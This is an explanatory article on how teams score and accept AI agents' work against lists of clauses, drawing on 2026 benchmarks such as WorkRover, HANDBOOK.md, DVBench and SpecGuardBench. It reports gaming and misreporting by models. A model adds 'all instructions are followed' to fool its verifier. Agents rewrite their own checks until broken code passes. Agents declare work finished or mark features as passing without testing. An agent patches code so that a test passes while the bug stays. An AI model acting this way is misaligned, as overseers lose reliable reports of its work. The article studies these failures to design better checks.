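| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best overall, but the fractional reward won the middle category by eight points. The test also used the same strict standard as the winning reward, which gave that reward an advantage. The untrained model already met every criterion about half the time, so its reward was far from sparse. (A mixture of the two rewards landed in between according to the paper, but the average it gives, 55.7, doesn't match its own category scores, which average 52.8.)

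A strict scoring formula didn't stop the model from misleading the verifier. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the verifier to pass them wrongly. The researchers retrained the verifier and added two criteria to every rubric, one of which rules out such self-evaluation. Under an all-or-nothing reward, failing either criterion fails the whole response, much as a failure clause would.

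*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compared the same two rewards on three smaller models. On the three benchmarks that measured how often a response met every constraint, the all-or-nothing reward did better in seven of nine comparisons, though some of the margins were small. The paper also points out that a fractional reward is ambiguous. A migration with no rollback and a migration that loses records but has a perfect rollback can both score two thirds, even though the agent needs to learn something different from each.

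### Scoring an attempt and accepting the work

A training score has to rank attempts, including failed ones, so that the model can improve. It can be useful to give the migration without a rollback more credit than a migration that never ran. When the agent delivers the work, the team needs an acceptance rule to decide whether to use it. The two clauses that passed won't help if the team has to restore the old tables.

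A team can give partial credit in training and still require every clause at delivery. But an agent trained on a summed score may have learned to skip the hard clause, in which case a strict acceptance rule will reject much of its work without changing the habit.

A developer can also put a strict rule inside the training score, so that some failures cancel credit and others only reduce it. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, does this within each dimension of its rubric. If the agent breaks one strict criterion, the whole dimension receives a penalty score. The method then averages the dimensions, so good results in the others can partly offset the penalty.

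### WorkRover's gates

*WorkRover* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses gates that apply to the whole task. The agents do office work across files and applications, such as reconciling spreadsheets. Each task has weighted criteria, some of which the designers mark as critical. Each critical criterion has a gate, and three more gates cover integrity, safety and files or data that the agent mustn't change. The work must reach a threshold score and pass every gate, because "Partial credit cannot offset gates."

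The migration could have these criteria, with a threshold of 0.75:

| Criterion | Weight | Critical | Attempt with an empty rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record arrives once, unchanged | 0.4 | Yes | Met |
| The new tables match the schema | 0.3 | Yes | Met |
| The rollback restores the original tables | 0.2 | Yes | Unmet |
| The code follows the team's style | 0.1 | No | Met |

The attempt scores 0.8, so it would pass on the weighted score alone, but it fails because the gate for the rollback is closed. An attempt that broke only the style rule would score 0.9 and pass. This method is looser than requiring every clause to be met, and it depends on somebody marking the rollback as critical.

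The same gates control the reward at the end of a training run:

reward = gate × [(1 − λ) × weighted score + λ × score for how the agent worked]

The gate is 1 if every mandatory requirement is met and 0 otherwise, and λ is at most 0.1. An empty rollback therefore makes the final reward zero, however well the agent moved the records.

WorkRover also gives credit for progress during the run, because the final reward alone would be a sparse signal. After each turn, a program checks whether the files are closer to meeting the criteria it can test. The turn that made the progress keeps at least half of the credit, and any earlier turns whose results it used directly share the rest. In an unfinished migration, the turns that copied records correctly could earn credit even though the final reward was zero. But if the agent fails an integrity or safety check, or changes protected data, every turn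 loses its progress credit.

With the same starting model and training budget, adding turn-level feedback improved results on all five benchmarks that He and colleagues used, including a gain of 5.7 percentage points on one that tests workflows across applications. Both versions had the gates, so this comparison doesn't measure what the gates contribute. The progress credit can still distort the training signal if an agent repeatedly writes and undoes the same change.

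## Accepting work only when every clause passes

WorkRover's gates protect the rollback only if somebody marks it as critical. A team can avoid choosing which clauses are critical by accepting a delivery only if it meets every clause. Several benchmarks from 2026 score agents this way. Some also publish results under looser rules, which shows how much unfinished work would pass under those rules.

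### What a company handbook requires and forbids

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks set in ten fictional companies. The researchers work at Surge AI, which supplies expert-written data for training and testing models. Each task comes with files, mock email and other office services, and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is short, such as "handle today's unread emails according to the handbook". The handbook determines what the task involves, and sometimes the right response is to put a case on hold instead of taking the requested action.

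The tasks have 824 criteria in total, with 3 to 27 per task. Of these criteria, 592 require an outcome and 232 forbid one. Each criterion has its own `verify()` function, a small program that inspects the final files and services, so grading doesn't use a model judge.

In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for departing university staff. The required criteria check that three interviews are in the calendar at the right times. The forbidden criteria check that the agent changed nothing else. The calendar started with 283 events and must end with 286, the mailbox must still hold its original seven messages, and the employees' rows in the staff list must keep their original values.

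An agent that did nothing would meet the criteria for the mailbox and the staff list but fail the task. An agent that scheduled all three interviews correctly and then sent an unrequested email would also fail.

### One criterion short

Each model attempted each task four times. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model passed every criterion in 21.9% of its attempts. Panavas and colleagues also calculated how often the models would have passed if they were allowed to miss one criterion per attempt. The last column is calculated from the other two.

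| Model | Every criterion met | One failure tolerated | Failed attempts that missed only one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 21.9% | about 46% | about 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default effort | 18.9% | about 41% | about 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% | about 13% |

Opus at maximum effort and GPT-5.5 have almost the same pass rate when every criterion must be met. However, nearly a third of Opus's failed attempts missed only one criterion, compared with about one in eight of GPT-5.5's. A team that can send work back would probably prefer Opus, since a larger share of its failures need only one fix.

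A delivery that fails only one criterion may still be unusable. According to Panavas and colleagues, the missed criterion is often a control, such as an approval or a hold, although they don't give a count. In one finance task, expenses over $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but an analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Opus looked up who had posted the approval, mistook him for the company's financial controller, and cleared the expense. Even if the rest of the reconciliation were flawless, the company would have lost the protection the rule was meant to provide.

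Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2% under the full rule in July 2026. In late November, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place at 52.3% on the HANDBOOK.md leaderboard, which appears on the page for *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's family of newer benchmarks. The near-miss figures in the table cover only the June models.

### Five conditions for one testbench

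A second benchmark, *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows what happens when a weaker rule leaves out whole conditions. Before a chip goes into production, engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and checks its outputs. Agents had to write testbenches for 95 designs from their specifications. They could run simulations but couldn't read the designs' code.

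A delivery had to meet five conditions. These are the results from November 2026 for the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex:

| Condition | Tasks that met it, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles. | 95 |
| It reports no errors on the correct design. | 90 |
| Its reference model, the part that predicts the right outputs, makes no mistakes on new inputs. | 67 |
| It detects all ten faulty versions of the design. | 53 |
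| It exercises at least 90% of the design on each of four coverage measures. | 35 |
| All five conditions | 20 |

These testbenches would have scored 100% on a benchmark that only compiled the code, 94.7% on one that ran them on the correct design, and 85.8% on one that averaged the share of faults detected. Under the complete contract, they score 21.1%.

A testbench that never reported an error could meet the first two conditions, just as a migration tool accepts an empty reverse step. Its lack of checks would show only when it was run on the faulty designs.

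The condition on the reference model needs its own evidence because the agent writes both the test inputs and the predictions. If the agent misunderstands the specification, the two can agree and both be wrong. Of the 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 made wrong predictions when Qian and colleagues supplied the inputs.

The total is low largely because 60 deliveries failed the coverage condition. Some of those testbenches may be useful, since an engineer could reasonably accept one that finds all ten faults and exercises 88% of the design. But the condition was achievable, because Qian and colleagues included a design only if a testbench written by human experts exceeded 90% on every measure.

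Readers often see only one of these figures. In Epoch AI's *Surface Evolver Bench*, agents write input files for a physics program that models liquid surfaces. The benchmark charts the average partial credit but includes the stricter pass rate, which shows how often agents finished the work, only in its data export.

### How small a clause should be

Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue against splitting requirements as finely as possible, which a team might be tempted to do when every clause must pass. Their dataset contains about 1,000 professional requests, such as staff schedules and procurement plans, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. A model judges each criterion, and a task counts as perfect only if the response meets them all.

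Under the rule of "maximum viable atomicity", a criterion should test the smallest meaningful unit of the request, even if that unit could be divided further. For example, a request for the notes of a C7 chord should have a single criterion that requires C, E, G and B flat. With one criterion per note, an answer of C, E, G and B would score 75%, although it names a different chord.

The same thing can happen in ordinary agent work. Suppose the migration team asks the agent to announce that the customer database will be unavailable on 14 March from 02:00 to 04:00 UTC. Splitting this request literally gives four criteria: the date, the start time, the end time and the time zone. The agent announces 02:00 to 04:00 New York time and scores three out of four. But New York is four hours behind UTC on that date, so the announced period begins two hours after the real one ends. The start time earned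 a point only because its criterion didn't mention the time zone. With a single criterion for the whole period, the announcement would score zero.

This problem comes from adding up the points. If every criterion must pass, the wrong chord and the wrong announcement both fail, however finely the team has split them. Literal splitting then has a different cost, because four criteria give the verifier four chances to make a mistake where one would do. (Splitting can also remove relations between clauses, so that all the parts hold and the whole doesn't.)

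Mehta and colleagues are mainly concerned with training, where partial credit is useful, and say that over-split criteria give a model misleading signals. This is plausible, especially for summed scores, but they support it only with the chord example and an argument. When they trained models on their rubrics, one small model, Qwen3-4B, went from meeting 57.9% of criteria to 73.4%. But those rubrics followed all five of their design rules at once, and they didn't train a second model on literally atomic versions, so the result doesn't test the claim about over-splitting. They list which rules matter as an open question.

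Counting the criteria a model meets can give a very different score from counting the tasks on which it meets all of them. Qwen3-235B met 73.9% of the criteria on average in one evaluation and met every criterion on 4.14% of tasks in another. The best model in the second evaluation, GPT-5.1, did so on 16.55%. When Surge AI released a benchmark of 75 requests, the top models scored under 40%. By late November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen led the leaderboard with 73.7%. Surge AI doesn't specify how it calculates the score in either the announcement or the leaderboard, so the earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

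### The arithmetic of long lists

An agent can be reliable on each clause and still be unlikely to meet them all. If it meets each one with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, it meets all n with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for twenty clauses.

The same calculation applies to the verifier. If it wrongly fails a met clause 3% of the time, it passes all twenty clauses of a perfect delivery with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so it rejects 46% of perfect deliveries.

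| Clauses | Agent meets all of them | Verifier rejects a perfect delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 14% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 46% |
| 40 | 13% | 70% |

With both error rates and twenty clauses, fewer than one delivery in five would be complete and accepted. To reject no more than 5% of complete deliveries, a team would need a verifier that wrongly fails only about one in 390 met clauses.

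A model judge with that error rate is impractical for very long lists. If it checked the 221 per-file clauses for the payments service in OverclaimBench one at a time, it would approve a complete review only about once in 840 attempts. A program that searches the transcript for each file's contents doesn't make these random errors.

A delivery with one unmet clause is falsely accepted only if the verifier makes a mistake on that clause, and adding other clauses to the list doesn't make that mistake more likely. The main drawback of longer lists is therefore that teams reject more good work by mistake.

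### Why clauses pass and fail together

These figures assume that clauses are independent, as the earlier five-criterion example did. An agent that meets each of twenty clauses 95% of the time could meet all of them in anywhere from 0% to 95% of its deliveries, depending on how the clauses are correlated.

The benchmarks suggest that failures tend to cluster. In DVBench, the best combination detected 85.8% of the faults on average. If it had detected each fault independently at that rate, it would have found all ten in about 22% of tasks, but it did so in 56%. Failures on the five conditions also cluster, though less strongly. Multiplying the conditions' separate pass rates predicts about 13 complete deliveries, but there were 20.

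In HANDBOOK.md, failed attempts missed several criteria at once more often than they would have if criteria failed independently, so there were fewer near misses. A typical task has about 13 criteria. If failures were independent, a model that passes all of them 22% of the time would pass about 57% of the time with one failure allowed. The actual figures were about 46% for Opus at maximum effort and 32% for GPT-5.5.

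Part of the explanation is that tasks vary in difficulty. An agent may detect every fault in a simple design and hardly any in a complicated one, and the average doesn't show this difference.

Several clauses can also fail for a single reason. In one medical task in HANDBOOK.md, the handbook set a six-month limit on lab results and barred staff from sending the insurer a request based on expired ones. The results in the file were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash emailed the request without opening them, and so failed the criterion that forbade the email as well as those that required a logged hold and an alert to colleagues.

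The same is true of work done in steps. Surge AI gives the example of an expense claim, where someone has to convert the currency, apply a daily limit and enter the result in a quarterly report. If the exchange rate is wrong, every later figure is wrong too.

Some clauses instead make each other harder to meet. In another of Surge AI's examples, a company's disclosure to the US financial regulator has to describe important developments but reveal nothing that the company hasn't already filed publicly. Adding detail helps meet the first requirement but risks violating the second. The chance of meeting both clauses in such a pair is lower than it would be if they were independent.

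The number of failed clauses is a poor measure of how much work remains. A migration that fails six clauses because of one wrong column name may take less time to fix than one that fails only the rollback clause.

### Checking the failures again

A team can reduce false rejects by checking failed clauses a second time. The next table compares several rules for a list of twenty clauses. It assumes that the verifier wrongly fails a met clause 3% of the time, wrongly passes an unmet one 10% of the time, and makes each mistake independently.

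| Rule | Perfect delivery rejected | Delivery with one unmet clause accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Check each clause once | 46% | 6% |
| Check failed clauses again and accept a second-time pass | 2% | 19% |
| Check every clause up to three times and take the majority | 5% | 3% |
| Check each clause once and tolerate one failure | 12% | 59% |

Rechecking failed clauses adds little work, because the first round of checks wrongly fails an average of only 0.6 clauses in a perfect delivery. It nearly eliminates false rejects, but it also gives an unmet clause a second chance to pass, which triples the share of incomplete deliveries accepted. Taking the majority result of repeated checks reduces both kinds of error but requires at least twice as many checks.

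Tolerating one failure is the worst of these rules at preventing partial completion. It would accept more than half of the migrations with an empty rollback, even though the verifier usually detects the problem.

Repeating a check helps only if its mistakes are random. A program gives the same wrong verdict each time, and a model judge may too. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a poem that had to avoid alliteration, which a judge could fail over the words "his heart". Asking the judge again might well produce the same answer. They instead changed the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants, which settled the disagreement. When a clause fails, somebody should first look at the evidence the verifier used. If the work is sound, the clause or its check needs correcting, and the correction will apply to every later delivery.

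Scoring the same work with both a strict and a lenient check can help find such clauses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* reports results under both kinds of check, and a response passes only if it satisfies all its constraints. A response that fails the strict check but passes the lenient one may have broken the instruction or may only have an unexpected format, so it is worth having a person read it.

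### Required and optional clauses

The other way to reduce false rejects is to require fewer clauses. If the team marks eight of its twenty clauses as required and the rest as optional, the verifier in the example would reject 22% of perfect deliveries instead of 46%. The verifier still judges the optional clauses, and the team can ask for improvements or accept the work as it is.

Mehta and colleagues use three categories of criteria in their rubrics. Most criteria cover what the user asked for. Bonus criteria cover extras the user would probably like, such as prices adjusted for inflation, and missing one does not lower a response's score in training. Penalty criteria cover mistakes to avoid, and meeting one earns nothing.

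It makes sense to require everything in the first and last categories for acceptance and leave the extras optional. The paper defines a perfect task as one that meets all its criteria, which, taken literally, include the extras. If so, some responses fell short of perfect because they lacked something nobody requested.

A percentage threshold is a poor substitute for this sorting because it doesn't restrict which clauses can fail. Surge AI's benchmark of professional tax work, DAYJOB: Tax, passes an attempt that meets at least 95% of the rubric. This is a demanding threshold, which the best model in late November, Claude Fable 5.2, reached in 15.6% of attempts. But on a list of twenty equally weighted clauses, it would still allow one failure, which could be the rollback.

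Before the agent starts, the team should decide which clauses are required and which are optional. If the team waits until delivery and only the rollback clause fails, it is easy to conclude that the rollback was optional all along. The agent shouldn't make this decision either, since it could mark the rollback as optional. Clauses that forbid something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of the old table, should be required even if a failure seems unlikely. Clauses about code style can be optional.

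## Writing a faithful check for one clause

Requiring every clause to pass protects a team only if each clause has a check that fails when the clause is unmet. Often the agent writes those checks. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. Coding agents were given one atomic clause at a time and asked to write faithful checks, meaning checks that reject every implementation that violates the clause and accept every one that satisfies it.

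### Atomic means separately breakable

The clauses come from 30 features of open-source Python projects, each with a written specification, working code and tests. Claude Opus 5 split each specification until every piece was a requirement that code could violate without violating any other. It had to copy each piece from the original text so that it wouldn't invent conditions based on the code.

The test is practical because someone can show that two pieces are separate by writing a version of the code that breaks one and still satisfies the other. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) defines an atomic requirement in a related way, as one that expresses a single property that input and output examples can validate.

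However, the test compares the pieces with each other, and a piece can still contain two conditions. One clause for the charting library seaborn is that a method "returns a copy of the Plot instance, so the original Plot object remains unchanged". The broken version returns a copy but also changes the original, so it meets only one of two conditions that a stricter splitter would have written as separate clauses. A check that only confirmed the result was a new object would pass this version.

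### Breaking one clause at a time

For each clause, the researchers needed code that broke that clause and nothing else. They produced it in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 wrote a version of the code that broke the clause, along with inputs on which the broken and correct versions behave differently.
2. The researchers ran the feature's original tests on the broken version and discarded it if the tests caught the fault.
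3. They ran both versions on the chosen inputs and kept the broken one only if the results differed. GPT-5.6-sol then judged three times whether the difference was a genuine violation, and the majority decided.
4. They ran the inputs written for clauses with overlapping code. GPT-5.6-sol judged whether every other clause of the feature still held, and the researchers discarded the version if one didn't.

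A clause entered the benchmark only if its own broken version and the broken version of at least one overlapping clause both survived. The second version is useful because a faithful check for clause B should accept code that meets B, even if that code breaks clause A.

This left 291 clauses. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them by hand and confirmed the models' decisions on 98%. The second step makes the tasks hard, because every broken version passes all the tests that came with the feature. The results therefore don't give an error rate for ordinary clauses.

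### One clause from an astronomy library

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, has a setting that selects the default cosmology, a model of the universe. One clause requires the function that validates this setting to raise a `TypeError` if the value is not `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object.

The broken version also accepts numbers and returns them unchanged. The original tests missed this because they ran that part of the code only on a class and on `Cosmology` objects. The inputs 1, 0, −3, 2.5 and `True` expose the fault.

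An agent had to submit a set of inputs and a check that works on any input. GPT-5.6-sol's inputs included values that should raise a `TypeError`, as well as `None`, several strings and a valid `Cosmology` object. Its check requires a `TypeError` if the value is outside the three permitted kinds. Otherwise, it runs the function and accepts any outcome, because the clause sets no requirement for permitted values. Any requirement for how the function handles the string "not-a-real-cosmology", which was one of the inputs, would belong in another clause.

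Zhong and colleagues scored this check as faithful. The correct code's error message mentions a string or a cosmology. A stricter check could easily have required those words, but it would have rejected valid code with a different message.

### Caught violations and false alarms

Each agent received the clause, the repository and a reference implementation. The researchers didn't tell the agents whether the reference met the clause, though in the main experiment it did.

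| Agent | Caught the violation | Rejected valid code | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 in OpenCode | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol in Codex | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the clauses. Each agent's share of faithful checks was 11 to 22 percentage points below its share of violations caught, because some checks that caught the violation also rejected valid code. Counting only caught violations would have put GPT-5.6-sol well ahead of GLM-5.3, although their checks are about equally faithful. The true shares of faithful checks could be lower, since each check was tested on only a few implementations and might have failed on others.

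Weak checks explained more of the missed violations than badly chosen inputs did. When the researchers supplied inputs known to expose the fault, the checks from Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still accepted about three quarters of the violations they had missed before. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly reports that model-written test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even with fault-triggering inputs and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

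An atomic clause is easier to test because its check has only one thing to establish, but the clause still has to be verified after splitting. If the three migration clauses were as hard as these, and GLM-5.3 wrote a check for each, all three checks would be faithful only about a quarter of the time, assuming each check's faithfulness is independent of the others.

The benchmark has no compound clauses for comparison, so it can't show how much the splitting helped. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, using 30 buggy versions of small Python functions.

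| What the test writer received | Bugs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The specification as separate rules, with one test per rule | 30 |
| The specification as a plain paragraph | 27 |
| No specification, only an instruction to plan the tests | 2 |

Nearly all the benefit came from telling the test writer what the code should do. Splitting the specification into separate rules caught three more bugs, though it might matter more in a long specification, since the functions here were small. The specification also prevented false alarms. Tests based on the separate rules rejected none of the correct functions, while tests written from only a short task description and an instruction to cover edge cases rejected 33%.

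### When the agent checks its own work

An agent that writes checks for its own work can usually see its code, which may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues simulated this on 100 of the clauses by giving the agents the broken code as the reference, while still instructing them to follow the clause rather than the code.

| Agent | Faithful | Caught the violation | Rejected the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
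| GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |

Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points. The agents could now see the violation in the code, but none caught more violations than before. When an agent's checks rejected the reference code, the agent had to decide which was wrong. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always decided the checks were wrong, and their final checks often accepted the broken code. The other two decided the code was wrong, so they kept catching violations, but their checks rejected the correct version much more often.

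The agent that left the rollback empty is in the same position. If it wrote the rollback check to match its own code, the team would have a separate rollback clause with a passing check but no working rollback.

In the benchmark, the agents hadn't written the faulty code. An agent that misread a clause while coding may well repeat the misreading in its check. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for programming tasks that the models had got wrong (*On the risk of coding before testing*). Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. The researchers had picked faults that were hard to expose, and most of the models were small, so the difference between the rates is more informative than how low they are.

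Describing the intended behaviour helps little if the faulty code stays in view. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used real bugs from Java projects and ran each test on both the buggy and the repaired code.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that endorsed the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
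| Buggy code and a description of its purpose | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The model had written the description from the buggy code, which probably explains why some tests in the third row still encoded the buggy behavior as correct. A team with a written clause doesn't have to infer the intention from the code. It can have the check written from the clause, either before the work starts or in a session without access to the work.

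A fresh session can write better tests than the builder even when the builder's code is right. In Sion and April's *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services correctly in every run, but its own tests caught only 85.1% of 46 faults that the researchers later planted. The same model in a fresh session caught 95.4%, writing its first tests from the specification alone and adding more after reading the code. In one case, the builder had correctly tied the keys that prevent duplicate payments to the user rather than the login session, but it never tested this, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

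GPT-5.5, from another provider, caught 85.1% in the fresh-session role, no better than the builder's own tests. This was only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. Still, the result suggests that using a different model does not remove the need to hide the builder's code and reasoning from the tester.

### Three demands on a check

A reviewer can learn a good deal about a check by running it on a few versions of the work, and so doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. The check should fail before the work is done, fail on a deliberate violation of its clause, and pass on a different valid solution.

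The first demand catches checks that pass whatever the code does. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), 8% to 14% of the tests from three coding agents were vacuous, as were 14% of the human-written tests. The rollback check can also pass vacuously. If no migration exists yet, the forward and back steps change nothing, so the tables match the copy. The check should also confirm that the forward step changed the tables. The first demand doesn't apply to clauses that only forbid a change, such as a clause that the mailbox must keep its original messages, because they already hold before the work starts.

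A check can meet the first demand and still accept a repair that doesn't work. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes such a case in Django. Calling `flush` on a command's output should immediately send on any waiting text, but it did nothing. The test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks that the underlying output was flushed at some point. A Qwen model made every write flush the output but left `flush` itself broken, and the test, which had failed before the change, passed. Gao's stricter test clears the record of flushes just before calling `flush`, and the repair fails it.

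To test the second demand, someone deliberately changes the code so that it violates the clause. Programmers call this mutation testing. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calls it a "falsification test" and recommends it especially when one agent writes both the code and the tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 165 applications, with an average of 74 broken versions of each, each violating a single requirement. The best agent's tests caught 55.5% of the broken versions, although code that the same agent wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. In one application, a `run` command had to accept several file paths, and the broken version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test missed the fault because it supplied only one path, whereas Claude Opus 5's test supplied two.

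The violation should be subtle. An empty reverse step is a good start, but one that restores everything except one customer's address tests the comparison better.

The third demand catches checks that accept only one way of doing the work. Human-written tests often have this problem. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined two coding benchmarks that take their tests from the developers' original fixes. Two model judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as having tests that could reject a correct fix. In one Django issue, a date field must not crash when someone submits an enormous year, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. In an example from *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a help command has to list a missing option. A fix that printed the option scored zero because the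 test also required the function to return the text.

When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 rejected fixes passed. Some of these may be wrong fixes that the looser tests let through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected fixes passed.

A team seldom has a second complete solution to try, but it can borrow the method from SpecGuardBench and use the broken version for one clause as a valid solution for the others. For the migration, the checks should give these results:

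| Version of the work | Schema check | Records check | Rollback check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No migration yet | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| New table lacks a required column that holds no old data | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Copy drops one customer, but the rollback uses a saved copy | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Reverse step is empty | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Finished migration | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An unexpected "pass" means the check is too weak, and an unexpected "fail" means it is too strict or depends on another clause. For example, if the rollback check required the forward step to produce the exact new schema, it would fail in the second row. The table doesn't cover a completely different design, so asking another agent for one is worthwhile when the clause matters.

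The reviewer should also read why a check failed, because a check that crashes on everything meets the first two demands. Sion and April counted 323 tests as invalid, then found that their own software had run 282 of them without the necessary arguments. Even after they corrected for this, the fresh session's tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Only 0.7% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program.

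### Clauses that need judgement

No program can decide whether an outage announcement reassures customers without playing down the risk. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a method that sorts atomic requirements by whether a formal tool can verify them before translating any into checks. A team could usefully sort its own clauses this way before the agent starts. Some clauses that seem to need judgement can be rewritten as observable tests. For example, "The rollback instructions are clear" could become "an engineer who hasn't seen the migration can follow the instructions and restore the test database".

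The remaining clauses need an independent judge. Sion and April adapt the independence rules in IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software. In their version, the verifier shouldn't share the builder's conversation or reasoning, the builder's software shouldn't start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier should gain nothing from the builder's success. For the announcement, the judge would see the clause, the text and the facts of the outage, but not the agent's explanation of why the text is suitable.

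The team can also test the judge much as it would test a program. It could give the judge an announcement that plays down the risk, one that would alarm customers, and two good ones with different wording. A judge that can't tell the bad announcements from the good ones shouldn't decide whether the clause is met.

Aggarwal and Hu did this on a larger scale, because deciding whether a test requires more than the written task also takes judgement. Their judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had to name the test lines responsible and describe a correct fix that would fail the test, so that a person could check their reasoning. The researchers then tried the judges on 206 tasks where human audits and other agents' results had already indicated the answer.

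| Judge | Bad tests flagged | Good tests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% |
| Both must agree | 89% | 4% |

The second judge didn't improve Claude's results here, but a team that doesn't know which of its judges is better would be safer requiring both to agree before it rejects work. Clear definitions also helped, as the two judges flagged 81% of the bad tests on a separate set of tasks when given full instructions and 72% when given a single paragraph that didn't define the scores.

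Error rates are probably higher in everyday use, because these 206 tasks had fairly clear answers. The judges' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 on those tasks but about 0.6 on the full benchmarks. On roughly one in ten tasks in the full benchmarks, the judges' scores differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, and Aggarwal and Hu marked those tasks as uncertain. A team could send such cases to a person who didn't do the work.

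## Clause lists that decide when an agent may stop

A good check for the rollback protects the team only if the agent can't finish without passing it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in most current agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. Giving the agent a list of requirements doesn't change this. *Harness engineering guide*, a set of practitioner's notes, reproduces a script that repeatedly gives an agent the same requirements document. Each time, the agent picks a feature, builds it, runs the tests and updates the document. The script stops when the agent prints a completion phrase, so the agent both maintains the list and decides when it is complete.

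A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and controls when it runs. In some newer harnesses, the agent only partly controls when it stops.

### A feature list that starts as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with software projects too large for one context window, which agents have to build over a series of sessions. Anthropic saw two kinds of failure. Some agents attempted the whole application at once and ran out of context with a feature half built. Others, starting a new session later in a project, saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the job done.

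To keep the agent from declaring the work finished too early, the first session expands the user's request into a file of features. For the request to build a clone of claude.ai, this produced over 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. One entry has the description "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", five steps for testing it, and a `passes` field set to `false`. In each later session, the agent reads the file, picks the most important unfinished feature, and works only on that. A feature that nobody has started therefore counts as unmet, whereas an agent that judges completion by looking at the code could overlook it.

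Later sessions may change only the `passes` field, and only after careful testing. The prompt includes a strongly worded instruction that removing or editing tests is unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features. Anthropic stores the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown document. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) points out that the format itself doesn't prevent destructive edits. A program could prevent them by comparing the file with the original after each session and rejecting any change outside `passes`. This check would be worth adding because an agent could otherwise satisfy "every entry passes" by deleting the failing entries.

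The session that builds a feature also tests it and changes its flag, so the clauses are not independently verified. Anthropic calls the first session and the later ones different agents, but according to a footnote they differ only in their first prompt. Anthropic found that the model tended to mark features as complete without proper testing. It would run unit tests or send a request to the development server, but fail to notice that the feature didn't work from end to end. Anthropic says that telling the model to test through an automated browser, as a user would, "dramatically" improved its performance, but the post gives no figures. The model still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

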